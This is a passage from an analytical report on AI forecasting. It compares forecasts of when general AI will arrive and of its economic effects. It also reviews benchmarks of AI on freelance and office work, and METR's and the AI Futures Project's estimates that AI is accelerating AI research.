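| Physical test | None | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from instructions |
| Human comparison | Easy for a typical college-educated person | Possible for at least some people |

For each question, Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a single distribution. The next table shows the median of each distribution at four points in time.

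| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 | 5.2 years |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5.7 years |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4.1 years |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3.2 years |

The Metaculus median date for general AI has moved back and forth. It was April 2030 in February 2025, moved later by three years over the next eight months, and was back in 2030 by October 2026. The median for weakly general AI moved later by 16 months between August 2025 and July 2026, then earlier by almost a year over the next three months. A single reading of either forecast is therefore weak evidence of when AI will arrive.

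The latest Metaculus distributions are also wide. The middle half of the distribution runs from March 2028 to October 2036 for general AI, and from September 2026 to November 2029 for weakly general AI. In late October 2026, about a quarter of the probability for weakly general AI was therefore on dates that had already passed. Some forecasters may not have updated their answers. But a past date can also be a reasonable forecast, because under the original rules the answer is the day a system's abilities became public, even if judges decide only later that it qualifies.

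Robotics probably explains only part of the 5.7-year gap between the two medians, because the question about general AI also includes a much harder conversation test. In October 2025, forecasters gave a median of May 2029 for Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test* (2022), 19 months after their date for weakly general AI and about four years before their date for general AI. If that test is about as hard as the one in the question about general AI, robotics accounts for at most about four years of the gap. This estimate is approximate because only 175 people had answered the Turing test question, compared with more than 1,700 for each of the other two.

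The easier question also has some requirements that the harder one lacks. Its original wording allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the AI's training data, which would be hard to guarantee for a model trained on much of the internet. The question about general AI also has no equivalent of the Atari game. A system could therefore meet the harder definition without meeting the easier one, and delays in meeting these extra requirements would make the gap between the two forecast dates smaller than the real difference in difficulty would suggest.

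The gap fell from 5.7 to 3.2 years between October 2025 and October 2026. Forecasters may have become more optimistic about robots, more confident about the long Turing test, or both.

Even the harder question requires much less of a robot than a job would. One successful assembly is enough, and the published conditions don't limit the robot's price. A laboratory might pass this test many years before a company could sell robots that do a mechanic's work at a competitive price. The software tests are similarly narrow, because none of them requires AI to do an occupation. The narrowness of the tests probably explains much of the 20-year gap between Metaculus's date for general AI and LEAP's date for AGI, even though only Metaculus includes a physical test. People also choose whether to forecast on Metaculus, and those who expect AI soon may be more likely to take part.

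Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave a later date than Metaculus forecasters for a question with identical conditions. In April 2026, traders in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* expected general AI in 2036, whereas the Metaculus median in March was September 2032. Manifold publishes an average, which a small chance of a very late date can make considerably later, and little play money was at stake in this market.

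### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked separately about AI's capabilities and their economic effects. According to Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop*, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Each respondent gave probabilities for three descriptions of what AI will be able to do by 2030. An ability counted only if AI could match the cost and reliability of people today, but it did not have to be in use.

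| Scenario | Knowledge work | Physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Robots unload dishwashers in some homes |
| Moderate | AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days | Robots wash dishes as fast as people do, and robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can |
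| Rapid | AI surpasses all freelance software engineers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers | Robots can help in any home or factory in the world |

On average, economists gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 61.4% chance and the slow scenario 38.6%. Klement on Investing reports that AI specialists and the public gave more weight to rapid progress, while superforecasters leaned towards slow progress.

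These figures can't show how far physical work will lag behind knowledge work, because each scenario combines the two. A person who expects AI to replace paralegals by 2030 but robots to struggle with dishwashers has to choose the scenario that fits best overall. Two people who disagree about which kind of work will be automated first could therefore give the same answer.

LEAP used very similar scenarios in its first wave in 2025, and critics objected to the scenarios and to how the institute reported the answers. A comment on titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that the slow scenario was too fast to serve as a baseline. Metaculus users, for example, did not expect household robots with abilities comparable to those in the scenario until 2032. Respondents had no slower option, and the label "slow" may have suggested that this was the least progress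 they should expect.

One of LEAP's authors replied that respondents had to pick the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached that scenario. The objection has since become much weaker for software, because AI has become much better at long programming tasks, but it remains stronger for robots. The objection also applies to Karger and colleagues' results, where the 38.6% for slow progress includes the possibility that AI will fall well short of the description.

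The institute misreported LEAP's results when it announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. The question had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. As titotal explains, a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

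A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let *p* be a respondent's probability of rapid progress, *a* the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it happened, and *b* the share that would choose it anyway if it did not. The average share that the respondent should expect is:

expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

If 80% of the panel would recognise rapid progress when it happened (*a*) and 10% would choose it by mistake when it hadn't (*b*), an answer of 23% implies a probability of about 19%. If the panel would be more divided, with *a* at 60% and *b* at 20%, the same answer implies about 8%. If *a* is 70% and *b* is zero, it implies 33%. LEAP didn't ask for *a* or *b*, so nobody can work out the probability from the 23%.

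The institute has corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The error doesn't affect LEAP's AGI forecast, because LEAP asked directly for the probability that a majority will agree. It also doesn't affect Karger and colleagues' 61.4%, because they asked for each respondent's own probabilities.

### The economy after rapid progress

Karger and colleagues also asked how the American economy would fare in each scenario. Without assuming a particular scenario, the median respondent in every group expects economic growth of 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in typical medium-term forecasts and 1.7% in long-term ones. If progress is rapid, experts expect growth of around 4% a year, with economists slightly lower at 3.5%. They also expect labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from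 62% to 55% by 2050. They attribute about half of that fall, or some 10 million jobs, to AI and the rest to other causes, such as an ageing population.

In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people in most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, at no greater cost. Even then, these experts expect more than half of American adults to be in the labour force twenty years later. Labour force participation understates the possible disruption, because it includes people who lose a job to AI and keep looking for another.

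Economists expect growth to stay near its historical trend, citing slow adoption, government policy, infrastructure shortages and the gradual effects of earlier technologies. Slow adoption could explain much of the forecast for 2030, but it is a less convincing explanation for 2050. Many respondents probably also expect people to move into work that AI makes more valuable, or that customers prefer a human to do.

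Forecasters on Metaculus expect a much larger effect. Their median forecast is that 39.7% of the American population covered by the statistic will have a job five years after AGI, compared with about 60% today. The middle half of the forecast runs from 17.7% to 55.6%. They also expect the world economy to be growing by 7.4% a year by then. Only 28 people answered the employment question, and 35 answered the growth question.

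Karger and colleagues found similar disagreement within their own sample. Most of the variation in long-term economic forecasts came from different views about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less came from different views about the pace of AI progress. Even if these experts agreed on when AI could do most human work, they would still disagree about how many people would be working in 2050.

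## How much knowledge work can AI complete from start to finish today?

A forecast of when AI will automate knowledge work depends on how much of that work AI can already do. In November 2026, the best AI system completed 41% of a set of freelance projects to a professional standard. On shorter tasks from office jobs, OpenAI reports that its spring 2026 models match or beat professionals more than 80% of the time. These figures are hard to compare because the tests use different work, judges and standards, and neither test measures the share of all knowledge work that AI can do.

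### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whole jobs. It consists mostly of work that freelancers had already done for clients. The researchers bought samples of past work from 358 freelancers they recruited through Upwork, an online marketplace. They added some projects from elsewhere and kept 240 after removing those with missing files or unsuitable formats. These cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis. The median project took the original professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, although a few took more than 100 hours or cost over $10,000.

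An AI agent, a model that can operate a computer as well as write text, receives a client's brief and files and must return finished work. One client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, plus realistic images of it in two colours of gold. Another wants a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, timed to a recorded voiceover.

Trained graders then compare the result with the professional's version. They pass it if it meets the brief as well as the professional's work does and a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass. Graders give no partial credit, so a floor plan that needs an hour of corrections counts the same as an empty file.

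According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public leaderboard, three graders decide each case by majority vote, with 94.4% agreement. That figure dates from the launch, when even the best agent failed 97.5% of projects. Two graders who each rejected 97.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time, so the figure shows little about how consistently people judge the much better work that AI produces now.

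The choice of projects could make the score too high or too low as an estimate for all remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves dealing with people, such as tutoring and customer service, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. But coding is one of AI's strengths, and they also left out back-end programming, which graders couldn't easily assess on the team's website. Every brief contains enough information to finish the job, because the freelancer who did the work supplied it. Real clients often don't know exactly what they want, and finding out is part of the freelancer's work.

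Freelance projects are also an unusual kind of knowledge work. An accountant or a civil servant has overlapping duties for the same employer all year, and has to consult colleagues and remember earlier decisions. A set of 240 separate projects can't test whether AI could do such a job.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The best score has risen more than sixteenfold in just over a year. The project counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

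| Date | Best system | Automation rate | Projects passed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| 10 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The first three scores are on the Scale Labs leaderboard. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported an early figure of 16.1% for Fable 5, but that figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects. The latest score comes from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen* (2026), a Dutch news article that reproduces the top of the leaderboard as it stood on 10 November. The technology analyst Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, found the same figure in the comparisons Anthropic published when it released the model the day before.

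Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%, a difference of one project. Scale Labs gives no margin of error, but chance alone could move a score near 41% on 240 projects by about six percentage points either way. Fable 5.2's lead is much larger than that.

Some of the rise since 2025 comes from giving agents better resources and support. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which announced the July results, reports that agents then had up to 24 hours, a virtual desktop with more than 30 professional applications, a powerful graphics processor when needed, and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. The organisation had also added a critic, a second AI agent that inspects the work as a demanding client would and sends it back until it approves the work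 or the budget runs out.

The Center for AI Safety found that the critic improved results, but it published no scores for older models under the new conditions, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 4.2% to 15.8% came from the models. The best evidence is the comparison between Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 8.3% in July with the same software and the same kind of critic. Most of the difference between their scores is probably due to Fable 5 being the better model. Its budget was three times as large, but mainly because it costs more to run, and most projects finished without reaching the spending caps.

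The same is probably true of the rise from 15.8% to 41.3%, provided the conditions didn't change much after July. Welingelichte Kringen mentions the same 24-hour limit but not the size of the budget. Fable 5.2 is cheaper to run than the model it replaced, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the same budget would buy more work.

These budgets are large compared with what freelancers charge. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, because only 15.8% of attempts passed, compared with the professionals' average price of $633. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the same cap would mean about $363 per acceptable result. Most attempts cost less than the cap, so the actual spending was lower, but these figures leave out the time a client would spend identifying failed attempts.

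The index's developers now claim that the score doubles every three months. The results so far fit that rate, but a score of 41.3% can double only once more because the maximum is 100%.

### What the agents get wrong

At launch, Scale Labs sorted the failed projects by cause, with some having more than one. Poor quality affected 46% of them, often because drawings or models looked amateurish or even childlike. In 36% the work was incomplete, with missing files or videos that stopped early. Technical problems such as corrupt files affected 18%, and in 15% the parts didn't match, as when a house changed shape between two views. The few successes were mostly sound effects, logos, advertisements, written reports and data retrieval. In November, Welingelichte Kringen listed much the same strengths and still named projects with many interdependent files as the hardest.

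A project's length was a poor guide to its difficulty for AI agents. When the Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long they had taken a professional, the July models' success rates stayed level or rose slightly for longer projects. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and code that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a fast-moving game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

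Some of these failures are hard to detect without opening the files. One client wanted a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had used an image generator instead of rendering the picture from the 3D model, which was crude and untextured.

The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human graders, but it failed on such cases. The developers adjusted the judge until it passed about 3% of older models' work, as the human graders had, and then tried it on newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human graders passed 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. Even if the judge passed every GPT-5.5 project that the human graders passed, they rejected at least about 65% of the ones it approved.

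The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can help developers compare them. But a benchmark graded by AI may greatly overstate how much finished work a client would accept, especially for new models whose mistakes look more professional.

### Tasks from 44 occupations

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025 (Patwardhan et al.), covers more conventional office work. Its tasks come from experienced professionals in 44 American occupations, including law, nursing and engineering, and call for documents, spreadsheets, presentations and similar files. A professional from the same occupation compares an AI's version with a human's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or declares a tie. This blind grading is an advantage over the Remote Labor Index, whose graders know which version is the professional's and may therefore be stricter or more lenient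 with AI.

At launch, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. The fact that a competitor's model came first is some evidence that OpenAI hadn't designed the test to favour its own products. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2, and its spring 2026 models scored above 80%.

GPT-5.2 passed only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Much of the difference between this result and those on GDPval comes from the choice of work. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as a test of tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web research and administration, which language models already do well. Their index contains far more design, video and 3D modelling. Salaried office work is probably closer to GDPval in subject matter, so the low freelance scores may understate what AI can do in an ordinary office.

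GDPval has a different weakness. It compares an AI's work with one professional's, and the better version may still not be what an employer needs. A contract can be clearer and better organised than the alternative and still omit a clause that the client needed. The tasks also come with instructions and background material, whereas much of an office worker's skill lies in knowing whom to ask and which problem to deal with first.

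Scores that give partial credit can be just as hard to interpret, because work that earns two thirds of the points may be a useful draft or may lack an essential part. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI systems on tasks that Epoch AI employees do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of the available points. They finished only 18% and 21% of the freelance projects.

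### Thousands of text tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group MIT FutureTech, covers many more occupations. The researchers tested 41 language models on 6,648 tasks from the O*NET database, with one or two realistic examples of each task. People with experience of the work rated the models' answers, producing more than 60,000 evaluations. Most examples would take a person between one and ten hours.

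The evaluators scored each answer from 1 to 9 based on how a manager would probably react. An answer scoring 4 to 6 is useful but needs editing, and one scoring 7 or higher is usable as it is. The table shows how often the models reached each of the top three levels, and how often the researchers project that leading models will do so by 2030.

| Quality, without any editing | Success rate, all models tested | Projection for leading models by 2030 |
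|---|---|---|
| At least minimally sufficient (7 or more) | 60% | 88% to 97% |
| At least as good as an average worker (8 or more) | 50% | 85% to 96% |
| Better than an average worker (9) | 27% | 78% to 91% |

The first column averages results from old and new models, both large and small. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, leading models gave minimally sufficient answers roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% of the time in the third quarter of 2025.

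The projection assumes that the failure rate will keep halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If the rate starts at 30% in late 2025 and halves every two and a half years, it falls to 15% in early 2028 and 7.5% in the second half of 2030, which is a success rate of about 92%. Mertens and colleagues treat their range as an upper bound, because progress could slow if developers find it harder to add computing power or improve their methods.

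Even 92% would apply only to tasks that suit language models. The researchers first used GPT-4 to remove any task on which a language model would probably cut a worker's time by less than 10%. They also included tasks that are only partly text. As a result, installation, maintenance and repair had the highest success rate of any job family, at 69%, while legal work had the lowest, at just under 50%. The 69% must refer to the written part of installation and repair jobs, such as instructions and records, because language models can't do the physical work.

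The standard is also lower than in the freelance test. Evaluators judged whether a manager would accept an answer, without comparing it with a finished professional version. They could easily miss a wrong figure in a plausible report that way. "Minimally sufficient" may be enough for an internal memo but not for work a firm sells to clients.

Longer tasks were only slightly harder for the models. The curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted to all their data is:

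ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(t)

Here *p* is the chance of a usable answer and *t* is how many minutes the task takes a person. The curve gives a 63% success rate for one-hour tasks and 57% for ten-hour tasks. The researchers call this pattern a rising tide, because AI improves at short and long tasks together. In the alternative, a crashing wave, AI would quickly go from failing almost all tasks of a certain length to succeeding at almost all of them, and workers would have little warning.

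### Time horizons for software tasks

The best evidence for crashing waves comes from METR's measurements of software work. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve of the same kind, with the AI's chance of success falling as the human time increases. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%. These lengths are the time a person would need, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works for 16 hours.

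METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists a 50% horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and in May METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

At the 50% horizon, AI fails half of its attempts, which few employers would accept from a colleague. The 80% horizon, which LEAP's software question uses, is more relevant to work that people want to delegate, and it was only about three hours in May 2026. Many jobs need even higher reliability, but measuring a 99% horizon would take hundreds of short tasks with no scoring errors, because one faulty task in a hundred could make a perfect record look like 99%.

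METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable because its current tasks are no longer hard enough. To locate the 50% point, it needs many tasks that the model fails and many that it passes. Once a model passes most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50% somewhere beyond them, and a different result on one or two tasks can move the estimate by many hours. Longer tasks would solve this, but METR would have to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one. So the lack of a higher value since May is not a sign that AI has stopped improving.

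Most of the tasks are also self-contained, and a computer can score the result, whereas a programmer at a company has to work with an old codebase, vague requests and colleagues who will maintain the code. Passing an automatic test doesn't guarantee that those colleagues would accept it.

METR's method gives strange results for other kinds of knowledge work. Its values for May 2026 imply a curve of success rate against task length about seven times as steep as the one Mertens and colleagues found for text tasks. On their flatter curve, the 50% horizon would be about 100 hours and the 80% horizon less than three seconds. Neither figure sensibly describes what the models can do, because when success hardly depends on length, a small change in the required success rate produces a huge change in the horizon. The Center for AI Safety decided not to calculate horizons for freelance projects for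 a similar reason. A multi-day horizon in software would therefore not show that AI can do several days of an architect's or a lawyer's work.

### From successful tasks to finished jobs

A high success rate on single tasks can still leave most jobs of many steps unfinished or wrong. Suppose an AI prepares a company's quarterly report in ten steps, from collecting the sales data to writing the summary, and each step depends on the one before. If it gets each step right 95% of the time and nobody corrects its mistakes, its chance of producing a correct report is:

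0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If an AI gets each step of a report right 95% of the time, and errors are independent, a ten-step report has about a 60% chance of having no errors. With 20 steps, the chance falls to 36%. To get ten-step reports right 95% of the time, the AI would need to succeed at about 99.5% of steps, which means making a tenth as many mistakes.

Checking can improve these odds considerably. Suppose a checker examines each step, catches half of the errors and sends them back for one more attempt, which also succeeds 95% of the time. The success rate per step rises to 97.4%:

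0.95 + (0.05 × 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.974

The chance of a correct report rises from 60% to 77%. It would be 89% if the checker caught 80% of errors, but 66% if it caught only 20%. Effective checking is one reason AI has advanced so quickly in programming, where an agent can run the code, see that a test fails and try again. An architect's drawing has no equivalent test that covers everything a client might object to.

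A second AI can do some of the checking, as the critic does in the Remote Labor Index, but it may miss the same things as the first. If neither model can use 3D software well enough to inspect a building from every side, more rounds of criticism won't reveal a missing wall. The failed AI judge shows how common such mistakes can be.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent and that longer jobs have more steps that must go right. If that were generally true, success rates would fall steeply with length, as they do on METR's software tasks. But they barely fall in the MIT study and don't fall at all in the Remote Labor Index. In much knowledge work, success seems to depend less on the number of steps than on whether the job includes something the AI can't do. If it does, making the AI more reliable on ordinary steps won't be enough to complete the job, but having a person do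 the one difficult part might be.

A person can also check the finished work, but the benefit then depends on how long checking takes. Suppose a professional spends one hour checking the AI's version of an 11.5-hour freelance project, the median length in the Remote Labor Index, and redoes it from scratch if it isn't good enough. With Fable 5.2's success rate of 41.3%, the professional spends an average of 7.8 hours per project, saving about a third of the time. With Fable 5's 15.8%, the average is 10.7 hours. With the 2.5% success rate of October 2025, it is 12.2 hours, which is slower than working without AI.

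On these assumptions, using AI saves time once its success rate exceeds about 9%, a level that Fable 5 was the first system on the leaderboard to reach. The estimate assumes that professionals discard every failed draft. If they could repair some, AI would save time at a lower success rate. But if checking took five hours, as it might for engineering drawings or a legal opinion, the success rate would have to exceed 43%, and even Fable 5.2 would fall just short.

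## Why do some forecasters expect all white-collar work to be automatable within a few years?

Claude Fable 5.2 still fails more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, yet some forecasters think AI might be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. They expect AI companies to hand more and more of their research to AI. Progress would then speed up until the resulting systems could do every other kind of knowledge work.

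The AI Futures Project published the most detailed forecast of this kind on 10 November 2026. In that update, Lifland and colleagues all think a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will more likely than not arrive in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, although the forecasters want companies to pause or slow down.

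### From coding to the rest of office work

The argument has four steps, and each depends on a different assumption.

| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| AI automates coding | AI that succeeds at self-contained tasks will also cope with large, untidy codebases, and make so few mistakes that engineers can stop supervising it |
| AI automates AI research | AI can learn to judge which experiments are worth running, much as it learned to code |
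| Research speeds up | Shortages of chips, data or good ideas don't cancel the gain from having more and faster researchers |
| The new systems master other cognitive work | Ability at AI research carries over to law, sales or architecture, or AI researchers can quickly train systems for each field |

Coding comes first because a computer can test most programs automatically and because AI companies employ many programmers, so they benefit directly from automating it. If AI automates coding and research but the last assumption is wrong, a few AI companies could need hardly any researchers while most offices still need nearly all their staff. Even if all four assumptions hold, the forecast date is when AI could do the work, and employers may not be using it that way by then.

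*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) made this argument widely known. In its scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to far exceeding human ability within 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. A year can be the most likely one even if more than half of the probability falls in later years.

### How the AI Futures Model produces a date

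The AI Futures Model is built around effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI, adjusted for improvements in training methods. If researchers find a way to train an equally good system with half the chips, each chip counts double from then on.

To predict when the automated coder (AC) will arrive, the forecasters must estimate how much effective compute it would take. They originally did this by extrapolating the trend in METR's time horizons for software tasks to the length at which they thought AI could replace a coding staff. But nobody knows what that length is, or whether any length would be enough. People also disagree about whether the trend will steepen, and their answer to that question alone can move the predicted date by many years.

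Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two other methods in August. One uses revenue and the other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They prefer uplift, and a simplified version needs only three numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the three, estimated that uplift was 2x, that the part above 1x was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to about 20x. After *t* months, uplift is then:

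uplift = 1 + (2 − 1) × 2^(t/5)

This reaches 20 when 2^(t/5) equals 19, which takes about 21 months and gives May 2028.

The date depends more on how fast the uplift grows than on its size today. Starting from 1.2x instead of 2x delays the automated coder by only a year, to May 2029. If the uplift starts at 2x but its excess over 1x doubles every ten months, the date moves to early 2030. The growth rate is also harder to measure, because it comes mostly from surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimate their own productivity. The estimated rate is still right if they exaggerate by the same proportion each time, but it is too high if they exaggerate more as the models become more impressive.

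Once AI has automated coding in the model, the main remaining human contribution is research taste, the ability to choose the experiments that teach researchers the most. AI's taste also improves with effective compute. This creates a feedback loop in which better coding and taste lead to better training methods, which raise effective compute and so improve coding and taste further. In August, the forecasters weakened this loop slightly by accounting for the fact that developers must train a new system before they can benefit from a new method, which makes very fast acceleration less likely.

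These were the three forecasters' dates for the automated coder in August, assuming that companies go as fast as they technically can:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

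All three use the same model, but their 90% dates are up to 40 years apart. Much of the forecast therefore depends on the numbers each person puts into the model and the adjustments they make afterwards.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Less than three months later, all the forecasters moved their dates earlier. Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). These staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

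METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had recently published because the calculation includes models that Anthropic hasn't released.

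The interval covers only statistical error. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other reasonable choices of method, and falls to 1.4 times when the calculation includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic may also have been catching up, which is usually easier than advancing the frontier. If so, its recent pace would be a poor guide to that of the whole field.

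It is even harder to say how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it today, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Staff, computing power for experiments, and new methods remain possible causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Those models arrived during METR's baseline period, so they are unlikely to explain a further doubling by themselves, but another similar advance could explain part of it.

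METR also looked for bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next 12 months and found no evidence of significant ones. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as more data came in. The index mostly covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could reveal only that material had been redacted and which conclusions depended on it. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the acceleration would risk "handing out a road map for others to go faster",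 according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had a commercial reason to appear to be advancing quickly. But METR compared its findings with Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the company had understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the July models had already passed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The estimate of a doubling is METR's judgement, and its staff didn't entirely agree about it, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

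### The November forecasts

Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's findings that if Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the change, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times its historical level. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of AI doing this by November 2026.

They then estimated the date of a SAR in several ways:

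| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report, assuming exponential growth | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the shares of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed from each extra ECI point | July or December 2027 |
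| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming that software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs that match the 1.7x estimate | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them depend on information about Anthropic. If METR's estimate, internal benchmarks or staff surveys are misleading, several of the dates will be wrong for the same reason.

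The forecasters get the February 2027 date by running the model many times with different values for its uncertain inputs, then discarding every run in which AI has not sped up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. Most runs fail this test, so the date depends on the unusual ones that pass. If those runs match because their inputs are close to the truth, this filtering is a sensible way to learn from new evidence. But if the model leaves out something important, filtering only selects the inputs that best compensate for the omission. The forecasters have looked into why so few runs pass and haven't reached a firm conclusion. When they also require the speed-up in May 2026 to have been about 1.2 times, the dates move later.

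METR's uncertainty matters just as much. METR says it would not be surprised if Anthropic's true acceleration were as low as 1.3 times. In that case, the acceleration due to AI would be only about 1.2 times, which is within the 1.15 to 1.3 times that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for this year. That would remove much of the reason for the update.

The group's dates have also moved in both directions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They later revised that figure to about 75%, and by August they put it at 70% to 90%. In November they concluded that the AI-driven part of the acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. As recently as August, Kokotajlo had given a SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

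Others who take the argument seriously are more cautious about the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI begins to automate AI research (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

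### Faster staff and a faster field

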